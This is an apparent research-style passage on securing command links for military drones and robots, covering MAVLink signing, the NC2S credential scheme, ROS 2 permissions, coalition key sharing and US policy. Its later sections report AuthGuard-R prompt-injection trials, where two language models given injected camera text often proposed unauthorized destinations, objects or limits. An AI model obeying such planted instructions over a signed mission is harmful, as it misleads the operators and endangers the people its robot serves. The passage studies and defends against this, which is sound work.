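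A random 32-byte key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, far too many to search, but MAVLink also lets a unit make the key from a typed password, which is easier to guess. An attacker who has recorded one signed message can then try passwords on a computer, without sending anything, until one produces the recorded tag. At a billion passwords a second, checking every combination of eight lower-case letters takes about three and a half minutes. The documentation also suggests random keys, and a military unit has no good reason to use anything else.

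### A Portuguese design for army vehicles

MAVLink signing shows that a message came from someone with the key, but everyone with the key can give the same orders, so a station that should only watch a drone's video can also order it to land. In November 2025, Rebolo and colleagues at Portugal's Military Academy and a research institute in Lisbon presented the New Command and Control System (NC2S), which checks separately who a station is and what it may order.

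A certificate identifies a device through a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to that device. Before a mission, the unit brings all its equipment together, and a certificate authority issues a certificate to every commander's terminal, ground station and vehicle. The certificate authority is a computer that stays offline and that the designers assume no enemy can reach.

A second document, the credential, grants permission and is signed by the tactical commander. It contains the public keys of one sender and one receiver, a start and end time, and a code for what the sender may do. A mission file lists the message types that each code allows. A station with a monitoring code can receive a robot's position, but the robot rejects any steering order from that station, even if its tag is correct. This check covers only the type of message, not whether a permitted order makes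 sense for the mission as a whole.

To connect to a robot, a ground station goes through these steps:

1. The station and the robot exchange certificates and check them.
2. The station sends its credential, and the robot checks the commander's signature, the dates, the keys and a list of cancelled credentials.
3. The two compare clocks.
4. They calculate a shared secret from their key pairs and derive two keys from it, one for each direction.
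5. They switch to a faster way of exchanging messages, in which every message carries a timestamp and a 16-byte tag.

Each direction has its own key, so an attacker cannot send a robot's report back to it as an order. The tag is computed with HMAC, a standard method that applies a hash function such as SHA-256 twice, using the key each time. The tag is 16 bytes long, which makes it practically impossible to guess. A receiver drops duplicates and any message whose timestamp falls outside a 400-millisecond window. The type, timestamp and tag add 25 bytes to each message, which take about 50 milliseconds to send at 4 kilobits per second.

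If an enemy captures a station, the commander asks the certificate authority to cancel its certificate and broadcasts the new list of cancelled certificates. Each device that receives the list passes it on and cuts any connection to the captured station. The commander can also cancel only a credential, which ends one permission without expelling the device, or replace it with a weaker one, for example to let the previous operator keep watching while another takes over. Over Wi-Fi, this kind of handover took between 49 and 87 milliseconds, compared with roughly 300 milliseconds for cancelling one connection and opening another. Most of this advantage disappeared when the chain included a tactical radio.

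If an attacker blocks the list of revoked credentials, devices that miss it will keep accepting commands from a captured station. The design limits this by giving credentials and lists an expiry date, and a device without a current list accepts no new credentials. Short lifetimes lock out a captured station sooner, but they also lock out the rightful operator if jamming prevents renewal. Rebolo and colleagues recommend short lifetimes for credentials but do not test what happens when a renewal does not arrive.

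Their security analysis lists attacks and explains in a few sentences why each should fail, but it includes no mathematical proof. The experiments measured speed and reliability, not resistance to attack. Dolev and Yao's example, in which one more layer of encryption made a secure protocol breakable, is a good reason to want a proof.

Rebolo and colleagues seem to overstate how much renewing keys limits the damage from leaked material. The new keys come from the same shared secret as the old ones, plus a short random number that one side sends to the other. Renewal shuts out an enemy who has only the current message key. But an enemy who has extracted a station's private key can calculate the shared secret, and then any later key for that connection if they can read its random number. The researchers list stronger protection for keys as future work.

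### A 400-millisecond window on a slow radio

A unit can tolerate a connection setup of 16 seconds over tactical radio because it happens rarely. The freshness window, however, applies to every message, and its published length is inconsistent with the published radio delays. A message and its reply took 839 to 968 milliseconds over the radios. If each direction takes half of that, a message is 420 to 484 milliseconds old on arrival, which is older than the window allows, so the receiver should discard it.

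Inaccurate clocks cannot explain this away. If the receiver's clock runs behind the sender's by e, messages in that direction look younger by e, and messages in the other direction look older by the same amount:

apparent delay there + apparent delay back = (true delay there − e) + (true delay back + e) = round trip

The two delays add up to 839 milliseconds, so they cannot both be under 400, whatever the clocks show, and messages in at least one direction should have failed the check. Yet Rebolo and colleagues report that no more than 1.29% of messages went missing on the radio connections, and that the commander's cancellations reached the vehicle.

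They do not explain the discrepancy. Their own messages may have traveled faster than the test signals, since they measured a one-way delay of about 0.4 seconds for one type of message. But that delay is right at the limit, and it varied by 50 milliseconds or more even under light load, so many messages should still have arrived too late. The prototype may have used a wider window on the radios, or counted messages before checking their age.

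The problem affects the link that carries the commander's permissions and cancellations, which are the messages a unit most needs after a capture. It does not affect steering in these tests, because the link from the ground station to the vehicle stayed on Wi-Fi. Widening the window to 2 seconds would suit these slower radios better, but an attacker could then hold back an order for more than a second before delivering it.

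A narrow window also requires accurate clocks. An ordinary quartz clock can drift by about 20 parts per million, or 1.7 seconds a day. Two clocks drifting apart at that rate would differ by 400 milliseconds after about five and a half hours, but would take five weeks to differ by MAVLink's one minute. NC2S compares clocks when a connection opens, so a long mission would need further comparisons or a reliable outside source of time.

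### Permissions between programs in the vehicle

ROS 2 can apply similar checks inside a vehicle, where a false speed order may come from another program. When its security functions are on, programs have certificates, and a signed file lists the topics each may publish on. A camera program without permission to publish speed orders could not send one to the steering program. According to Rout and Kumar, Dieber and colleagues identified unauthorized publishing as one of the main risks in ROS. Rout and Kumar also cite work by DiLuoffo and colleagues on balancing security and speed in ROS 2.

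Programs check each other's certificates and permissions mainly when they first connect, which slows the start of a mission. After that, each message takes extra time because the sender has to compute a tag for it and usually encrypt it, and the receiver has to check the tag and decrypt the message if it was encrypted. For a short speed order, this should take little time. NC2S, a different system, needed about one millisecond on the vehicle to process a whole message, which is 5% of the time available in a control loop that runs 50 times a second. Camera images and laser scans are thousands of times larger than a speed order, so protecting them takes longer. A designer could encrypt only what an enemy would want to see and authenticate everything that can move the vehicle.

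Permissions limit a compromised component to the kinds of messages it is allowed to send. A compromised steering program can still send false speed orders, because it has permission to send speed orders. FFI's researchers expected this weakness on the THeMIS.

### Valid orders that the vehicle should not obey

Signing defeated the hostile base station in the 5G experiment because the base station had no key. An enemy who captures a ground station does have a key, and the vehicle will accept the enemy's orders until it receives a cancellation. Suppose the enemy takes the station at noon, the commander notices at 12:20, and the cancellation reaches the vehicle two seconds later. Rebolo and colleagues measured only those two seconds. During the other 20 minutes, the vehicle's protection depends on what the station was authorized to do.

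A stolen key is worse in one respect, because the owner still has the equipment and may not notice the theft. Designers can make keys hard to copy by storing them in a chip that will not release them. But if the ground station is captured or infected with malicious software, the chip will still produce a tag for any order the station's software sends it.

The last case involves no attacker. An operator who means square 3, 4 and types 5, 4 sends an authentic order to go to the wrong place. So does an operator misled by false information, or a language model that has followed a planted sign. An authentication tag ties an order to a key, but it cannot establish whether the order is wise, lawful or even intended.

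### Sharing keys with allies

An alliance whose members take control of each other's vehicles has to decide who receives which keys. With 12 ground stations from four countries and 40 vehicles, a separate shared key for each station-vehicle pair means 480 keys to create, deliver and replace. One key for everybody is simpler, but a single capture exposes all 40 vehicles. MAVLink's standard libraries support only one key per link. A unit should load that key over a cable or another secure connection, which is difficult if the vehicle is already in another country's airspace.

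With certificates, the 52 devices need only one key pair each, but the certificate authority becomes the difficulty. If each country runs its own, every vehicle must trust all four, and an enemy who breaks into the weakest can issue valid identities. NC2S would limit the harm, because anyone with a certificate also needs a credential from the commander to command anything. But it has one certificate authority and one commander at the top, and allies would have to agree on which country provides each. Rebolo and colleagues propose letting secondary commanders sign credentials within set limits, which would suit a coalition better.

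They modeled their permissions on STANAG 4586, a NATO standard for controlling unmanned aircraft. The standard divides control into levels, from receiving an aircraft's data to flying it through takeoff and landing. Countries can use these levels to agree on what an allied station may do, but the station still needs a key that the vehicle will accept.

### What the rules require

US rules for command links have focused on encryption. The Department of Defense's *Encryption of Imagery Transmitted by Airborne Systems and Unmanned Aircraft Control Communications* (2011) required all control links to unmanned aircraft to use encryption that meets a federal standard, and links to armed aircraft to use equipment certified by the National Security Agency (NSA). It replaced two memos from 2009, the first issued four months after US forces found drone video on a militant's laptop in Iraq. The NSA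 was to supply or approve the keys, so an allied station would presumably need the NSA's consent to join a link.

The released text of the rule does not mention authentication. Certified equipment may well provide it, but a unit could follow the rule using an ordinary cipher and still have a link on which an attacker can flip bits. The rule also exempted drones under 20 pounds until encryption became practical for them, let senior commanders approve exceptions for operational reasons, and did not cover ground vehicles. A broader policy for unmanned national security systems, CNSSP-28, calls for encryption on all command and control links, according to *Unmanned systems vulnerable to the enemy* by Sheets, who works for Curtiss-Wright, a company that sells security equipment to the military.

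The United States has since loosened its controls on small drones. In May 2018 the Pentagon suspended the use of all commercial off-the-shelf drones over security concerns, and then allowed them only by waiver. The Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025) later let colonels and officers of equal rank authorize small drones themselves. In interim guidance from January 2026, the Department of the Army (2026) acknowledged that buying such drones quickly and in large numbers would "require the Army to assume more cybersecurity risk".

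Under that guidance, a drone of up to 55 pounds needs no formal security authorization if neither it nor its controller connects to the department's network. The Army calls this a closed loop, but the loop includes the radio link between the drone and its controller, which an enemy can reach. This condition therefore mainly protects the Army's network from the drone. Commanders must still ensure that the data a drone transmits is protected, and the guidance excludes drones that collect intelligence. The guidance doesn't specify how commanders should protect the link, and a drone running PX4 with its default settings would accept unsigned orders.

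These rules are weak evidence of how many links are protected. The 2011 rule has exemptions that could let a small drone comply without encryption, and an encrypted drone could comply and still accept altered orders. To judge the level of protection, an outsider would need inspection results that cover authentication as well as encryption.

The algorithms behind certificates and signatures will change next. Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that, from January 1, 2027, new US national security equipment must use algorithms that should withstand quantum computers. The Department of War's *Post Quantum Cryptography Strategy* includes weapon platforms in this change. The new signatures will slow connection setup on slow radios. The NSA specifies the new standard's largest signatures for these systems, and each takes 4,627 bytes instead of 64, or more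 than 9 seconds to send at 4 kilobits per second. A connection like NC2S's needs at least five signatures, so they alone would take over 45 seconds, compared with 16 seconds for the whole setup now. The tags on individual orders would stay short, because quantum computers pose little threat to them.

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that researchers testing unreleased AI models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that these were no immediate threat to the public. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, neither the companies nor the government has identified the affected standards. The announcement is therefore a good reason to build vehicles whose cryptographic algorithms a unit can replace, but it is not evidence that anyone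 can now forge an authenticated command.

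## Limiting what an accepted command can do

An enemy who has captured a ground station and its key can send a robot an order that passes every check on the sender. The robot's software can still examine the ordered action and refuse it if it is dangerous or outside the robot's mission.

### Two tests for an action

One test of an accepted command is whether the action is safe in the vehicle's current situation. Driving forward may be safe on an empty road but not when someone is standing 2 meters ahead. The other test is whether the action is part of the authorized mission. A robot carrying supplies for one platoon could drive to a different platoon without hitting anything, but the trip would fail this test because nobody authorized it.

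Chepuri and Srivastava (2026), in *AuthGuard-R*, require an action to pass both tests. In words, their rule is:

execute a only if S(s, a) = 1 and a is in the set that mission M allows in state s at time t

Here, a is the proposed action, and s is the state of the vehicle and its surroundings, such as the vehicle's position and battery charge. The safety test S gives 1 for a safe action and 0 for an unsafe one. The allowed set depends on state and time, so a mission can let a robot open its cargo box at the destination but not on the way, and can end all permissions at noon.

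The geofence in DroneServer is a simple test of the second kind, and it checks only position. The credentials in NC2S limit which types of message a station may send. A signed mission can also limit the contents of those messages, such as the destination.

The second test protects against a captured station only if the station cannot rewrite the mission. If one key signs both orders and missions, the enemy can sign a new mission that allows anything. A commander elsewhere therefore has to sign the mission with a key that the station does not hold. Chepuri and Srivastava assume that nobody has stolen the signing key, so whoever deploys their design has to keep the two keys separate.

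### Signed missions and labeled information

AuthGuard-R is a program that stands between a language model and the robot it commands. The design assumes that an attacker may control everything the model outputs, so the model can propose actions but cannot authorize them.

The operator first describes the task in ordinary words. Software turns the description into a form that lists the robot, the permitted actions, objects and regions, limits on quantities such as speed, any conditions, and an expiry time. A language model may help fill in the form, but the operator must confirm it. If the request was to take a package "to the office" and there are several offices, the operator must specify which one. The operator then signs the form, which replaces the original description as the command.

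While the robot works, every piece of information has a provenance label, which records whether it came from the operator, a supervisor, trusted sensors, the camera, sound, retrieved documents, the robot's memory or the model itself. The label determines which fields the information may change, but does not indicate whether the information is true. A trusted sensor may update the robot's position, but only an authenticated operator or supervisor may change the destination, the object to carry, or the permission to record video.

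In Chepuri and Srivastava's main example, a hospital robot has a signed mission to take medicine to Station 101. Its camera picks up a notice that the station is closed and that all deliveries should go to Station 103. The model plans a safe route to Station 103, but the program rejects it because the signed destination is Station 101. If the notice is genuine, the operator can sign a new version of the mission, which replaces the old one.

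The program also rejects missions that have expired, that the robot has already completed, or that were signed for a different robot. It keeps a log in which each entry depends on the one before, so later tampering can be detected if a trusted outside service holds a recent copy of the log's final code. If a field is missing or a check fails to run, the program refuses the action.

Chepuri and Srivastava prove that an action outside the mission can pass these checks only if an attacker forges a signature or finds two missions with the same hash, both of which should be practically impossible. The proof assumes that the program has no bugs and receives a correct description of the action and the robot's state.

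### What the 240 trials tested

The first experiment used no language model. Chepuri and Srivastava wrote eleven actions that were safe but unauthorized, and seven that were legitimate. A safety test alone accepted all eleven unauthorized actions, as they had intended. When they added the authorization test, the system rejected those eleven and accepted the seven legitimate ones.

They then gave two language models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B, an authorized mission and an injected instruction, placed for example in text from a camera. In half the trials, the injection followed a fixed template that became more forceful over up to three rounds. In the other half, a second copy of the model rewrote the injection after reading the first copy's response. The table shows how often each model proposed the change the attacker wanted.

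| Change | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| A different object | 17 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| A limit exceeded, such as speed or force | 3 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Untrusted text treated as a mission update | 2 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| An area outside the mission | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| A different goal, such as a new destination | 1 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| A tool the mission had not granted | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
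| All changes | 23 of 120 | 86 of 120 |

AuthGuard-R rejected all 109 unauthorized actions. The attacker's success rate would change almost fourfold if a unit replaced one model with the other, which is a good argument for a check outside the model.

The 109 rejections are weaker evidence than 109 independent tests would be, because the program compares fields by fixed rules and always returns the same result for the same action. If a model proposes the same wrong package in ten trials, those trials repeat one test. The trials also never tested the program on an ungranted tool, because neither model proposed using one.

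Chepuri and Srivastava call the results preliminary. The models proposed actions in symbolic form, and no robot or simulator carried them out. The seven legitimate actions are also too few to show how often the program would block real work. Even a program that wrongly blocked a third of legitimate actions would have about a 6% chance of accepting all seven chosen at random.

One of the Claude runs exposed a fault in a mission. The robot was supposed to return to base only when its battery was low, but the signed mission lacked that condition, so the program accepted the model's proposal to return. After Chepuri and Srivastava added the condition and resubmitted the same action, the program rejected it.

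The limits on a military mission could have much more serious gaps. If they let a robot go anywhere in a district and the enemy holds part of it, a false order can send the robot to the enemy. If the sign about a mined road directs the robot onto another road inside the permitted region, the limits allow that turn too. Even a well-written boundary, like DroneServer's geofence, fails if the robot's reported position is false.

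### Four orders on a patrol

For example, an armed robot patrols a square kilometer around a depot from 06:00 until noon. A commander at a distant headquarters has signed its mission. The local ground station may choose waypoints inside that area and set speeds up to 3 meters per second, but the mission does not allow the robot to fire. At 09:00 an enemy captures the station and sends the robot four orders.

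| Order | Is it safe? | Is it in the mission? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to a waypoint inside the square | Yes | Yes | The robot goes |
| Go to a waypoint outside the square | Yes, the road is clear | No | The robot refuses |
| Return to the depot | Yes, the route is clear | Depends on how the commander wrote the mission | The robot returns or refuses |
| Fire at an approaching truck | Depends on who is near the truck | No | The robot refuses |

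The enemy can use the first order to hold the robot in the north while others cut the southern fence. The commander could reduce this risk by requiring the robot to pass every side of the square at least once every 30 minutes. A full circuit takes about 22 minutes at top speed, so the software would have to reject waypoints that left too little time to complete one. The enemy could still act between passes.

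Refusing the second order keeps the robot near the depot, but the same rule would stop a genuine operator from using it to follow an intruder across the boundary until headquarters signed an extension.

The recall is harder to limit. Under a strict mission, the robot returns only if its battery is low or headquarters has signed the recall. If the station had stayed in friendly hands and its operator had learned that artillery was about to hit the patrol route, the robot would have rejected the operator's recall. Headquarters could not have sent a signed one because its link was jammed, so the robot would have stayed and might have been destroyed. Under a loose mission, any station can recall or halt the robot, so the enemy can end the patrol with one message.

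Let p be the chance that the order is false, F the harm from obeying a false order, and G the harm from refusing a genuine one. Obeying does less harm on average when:

p × F < (1 − p) × G, or equivalently p < G ÷ (F + G)

Suppose that obeying a false recall does 1 unit of harm, because the patrol is abandoned, and ignoring a genuine one does 20, because the robot is destroyed. The robot should then obey a recall unless it is more than 95% likely to be false. If shooting the wrong people does 1,000 units of harm and missing a genuine target does 1, the robot should obey an order to fire only if the chance that the order is false is below about 0.1%. These figures are invented, but they show why a robot can sensibly require much stronger evidence for an order to fire than for a recall on the same mission.

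A halt can do far more harm than a recall. If enemy soldiers can capture the stationary robot, obeying a false halt also does 20 units of harm, and the threshold falls to 50%. A recall is relatively harmless only if its destination comes from the signed mission. If the order can supply the destination, or if the station can change the robot's stored home position, a recall can send the robot anywhere.

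### Asking a second person

When an order is too risky to accept and too important to refuse outright, the robot can wait while a second person decides. The question must not go back to the source of the order, as DroneServer's did, because in the patrol example that source is the captured station.

The robot could instead use a satellite terminal to ask headquarters whether it may leave the square for a particular grid position. Headquarters would sign an answer that covers only that order and soon expires. AuthGuard-R similarly ties each approval to an exact mission version and action, and lets a mission require one or more approvals depending on the risk. If firing requires three approvals, an enemy with two of the approvers' keys still cannot authorize it.

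The benefit depends on how separate the two channels are. If the enemy has a 1% chance of taking over the station during a mission and a 1% chance of taking over the headquarters terminal, and the two events are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000. The events would not be independent if both computers installed the same malicious update. The approver also needs independent information. An officer who knows the robot's situation only from telemetry that passes through the captured station may approve a harmful order because false reports make it look reasonable.

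Waiting for approval also carries risks. The patrol robot can drive 180 meters in one minute, so the mission plan has to specify what it does until the answer arrives. An enemy can prevent approval by jamming the satellite channel, which is acceptable when the order is to fire but could be disastrous when it is a recall. The enemy can also send dozens of borderline orders to tire the approvers, which is a reason to block a station after a few of its orders are refused.

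Headquarters could recall a robot with a one-way message. Before the patrol, it would choose a random secret number and load only the number's hash onto the robot. To recall the robot, headquarters would broadcast the number, and the robot would hash it and compare the result with the stored hash. An enemy who controlled the captured station or took the robot apart could not work out the number in advance. The number can be as short as an NC2S tag, and the check needs no clock. The enemy could still block or delay the message, and each number works only once.

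### When the link is lost or suspect

An enemy with a jammer can exploit any fixed response to a lost link. A patrol robot that stops is easy to capture. If it returns instead, the enemy can end every patrol by jamming the link, and can wait along the return route if it is always the same. A robot that continues is hardest to disrupt, but a genuine recall cannot reach it. An aircraft may be unable to stop, or may only be able to hover until its battery runs out.

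The allowed responses can change with place and time, since no single response suits a whole mission. The depot robot might continue its patrol for 20 minutes without a link and then drive to the nearest shelter, with its weapon locked throughout. Chepuri and Srivastava suggest authorizing a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, returning to a marked safe position or requesting help, each under narrow conditions. The conditions matter because an attacker can try to fake the emergency.

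A suspect link requires a different response, since some of its messages may be genuine. If the robot ignored the link after every alarm, a detector with the GVR-BOT's false-positive rate would repeatedly cut off the operator. The robot could instead accept fewer commands, refusing new waypoints but still obeying a halt or the secret recall number. Only headquarters should be able to restore full permissions, using its own key, because otherwise an attacker on the link could send a false all-clear.

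Several attack drones can continue an attack after losing contact with their operators. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, describes the quadcopters that Ukraine used against Russian airfields in June 2025. Operators selected the final groups of targets, but the drones could adjust their flight path after losing the pilot's signal. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could also pursue a target without a connection once a person had selected it. A 2021 United Nations report on Libya led some analysts to believe that the Turkish Kargu-2 had attacked without an operator's involvement, but its manufacturer denies this.

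### Fewer orders to forge, but less chance to intervene

A vehicle that plans its own route may need to be sent only one goal, so an attacker has few orders to forge. If the vehicle switches off its receiver once it has the goal, the attacker has to target its sensors or the data it carries.

Russia and Ukraine have both built weapons on this principle, though jamming is a more immediate reason to do so than forged orders, which are far less well documented in war. According to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia's V2U attack drone, deployed in February 2025, is autonomous. Just Security writes that it can operate where radio control is impossible and can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator.

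The Trump administration wants to speed up the US military's use of AI, and in June 2026 it ordered a review of US rules on autonomous weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research center CSIS, supports building more AI into the armed forces. It proposes treating the whole chain of steps, from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system with its own doctrine, tactics and training.

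Opponents of autonomous weapons are mainly concerned about human control over the use of force. Human Rights Watch (2023) and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic call for a treaty that would prohibit some of these weapons and regulate others. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reports that a growing number of states and private organizations want regulation or a ban for ethical reasons. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

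An example in Just Security also illustrates the problem of recall. A brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the original order allows the drones to hunt for individual tanks. The commander could decide if the link were working, but otherwise the decision falls to the software. If every drone runs the same software, they may all make the same mistake.

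An expiry time limits how long a fleet can follow a mistaken command when it has no link to its commander. If the fleet leaves on a six-hour mission with a wrong boundary, it can follow that boundary for all six hours, even if the commander notices the mistake after five minutes. A 20-minute mission would limit the error to 20 minutes, but the fleet would need 18 missions to cover the six hours, and each upload would give an attacker another opportunity to interfere.

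A more autonomous vehicle needs fewer messages, but each one is more valuable to an attacker, so the number of messages is a poor measure of the risk. A vehicle that steers itself but still accepts a halt, a recall and a newly signed mission avoids most of the exposure that comes with remote control. Its commander can still correct a mistake unless the enemy blocks those messages.

### What weapons policy requires

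The main US policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers weapons that select and attack targets without further human involvement, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Designers must include safety features, protection against tampering, and cybersecurity. The level of protection must match the possible consequences of "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system". A missile carrier therefore needs stronger protection than a smoke grenade launcher, because a hijacker could do more harm with it.

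The directive lists cyberattack, jamming, spoofing and supply chain infiltration among the causes of failure. Testing must assume an adaptive enemy, and after a weapon enters service, its owners must watch for changes that could make it easier to interfere with. The directive calls for reducing the risk of failure but not for eliminating it, because it specifically rejects minimizing that risk by never attacking.

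The directive requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator, which resembles the test of whether an action belongs to the mission. If the weapon cannot do so, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator. On a hijacked link, that input would come from the hijacker, so ending the attack is the safer choice when the link is in doubt. The directive has no separate rule for a lost link, but by definition a semi-autonomous weapon that loses contact may still attack only the targets an operator has selected.

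The directive does not cover unarmed vehicles such as the supply robots in earlier examples, although a hijacked one could run someone over. It does not specify how to authenticate an order or which actions need a second approval, and it leaves cybersecurity to other Pentagon rules. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive this in an urgent case. Human Rights Watch wants the reviews to be transparent and the waivers limited, and points out that the directive does not bind the CIA.

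Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review. Just Security observes that some weapons count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy, since they are technically able to operate autonomously. Doctrine and policy do not restrain an enemy who has taken over the controls. If only a setting keeps a weapon from choosing its own targets, an attacker with a valid key might be able to change it. Putting the restriction in the signed mission, or in hardware that no order can reconfigure, would protect against this.

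The policy is under revision. According to CSIS, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives the deadline as early September. The January 2023 version still appears to be the latest public one.

British and NATO policies also emphasize human responsibility. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes a British rule from November 2024 that requires "appropriate human oversight", and NATO principles that call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. These phrases alone do not settle what should happen after a hijacking. An enemy officer who steers a captured weapon is also a human exercising judgment, so a rule against loss of control has to specify whose judgment counts and how the weapon verifies it.
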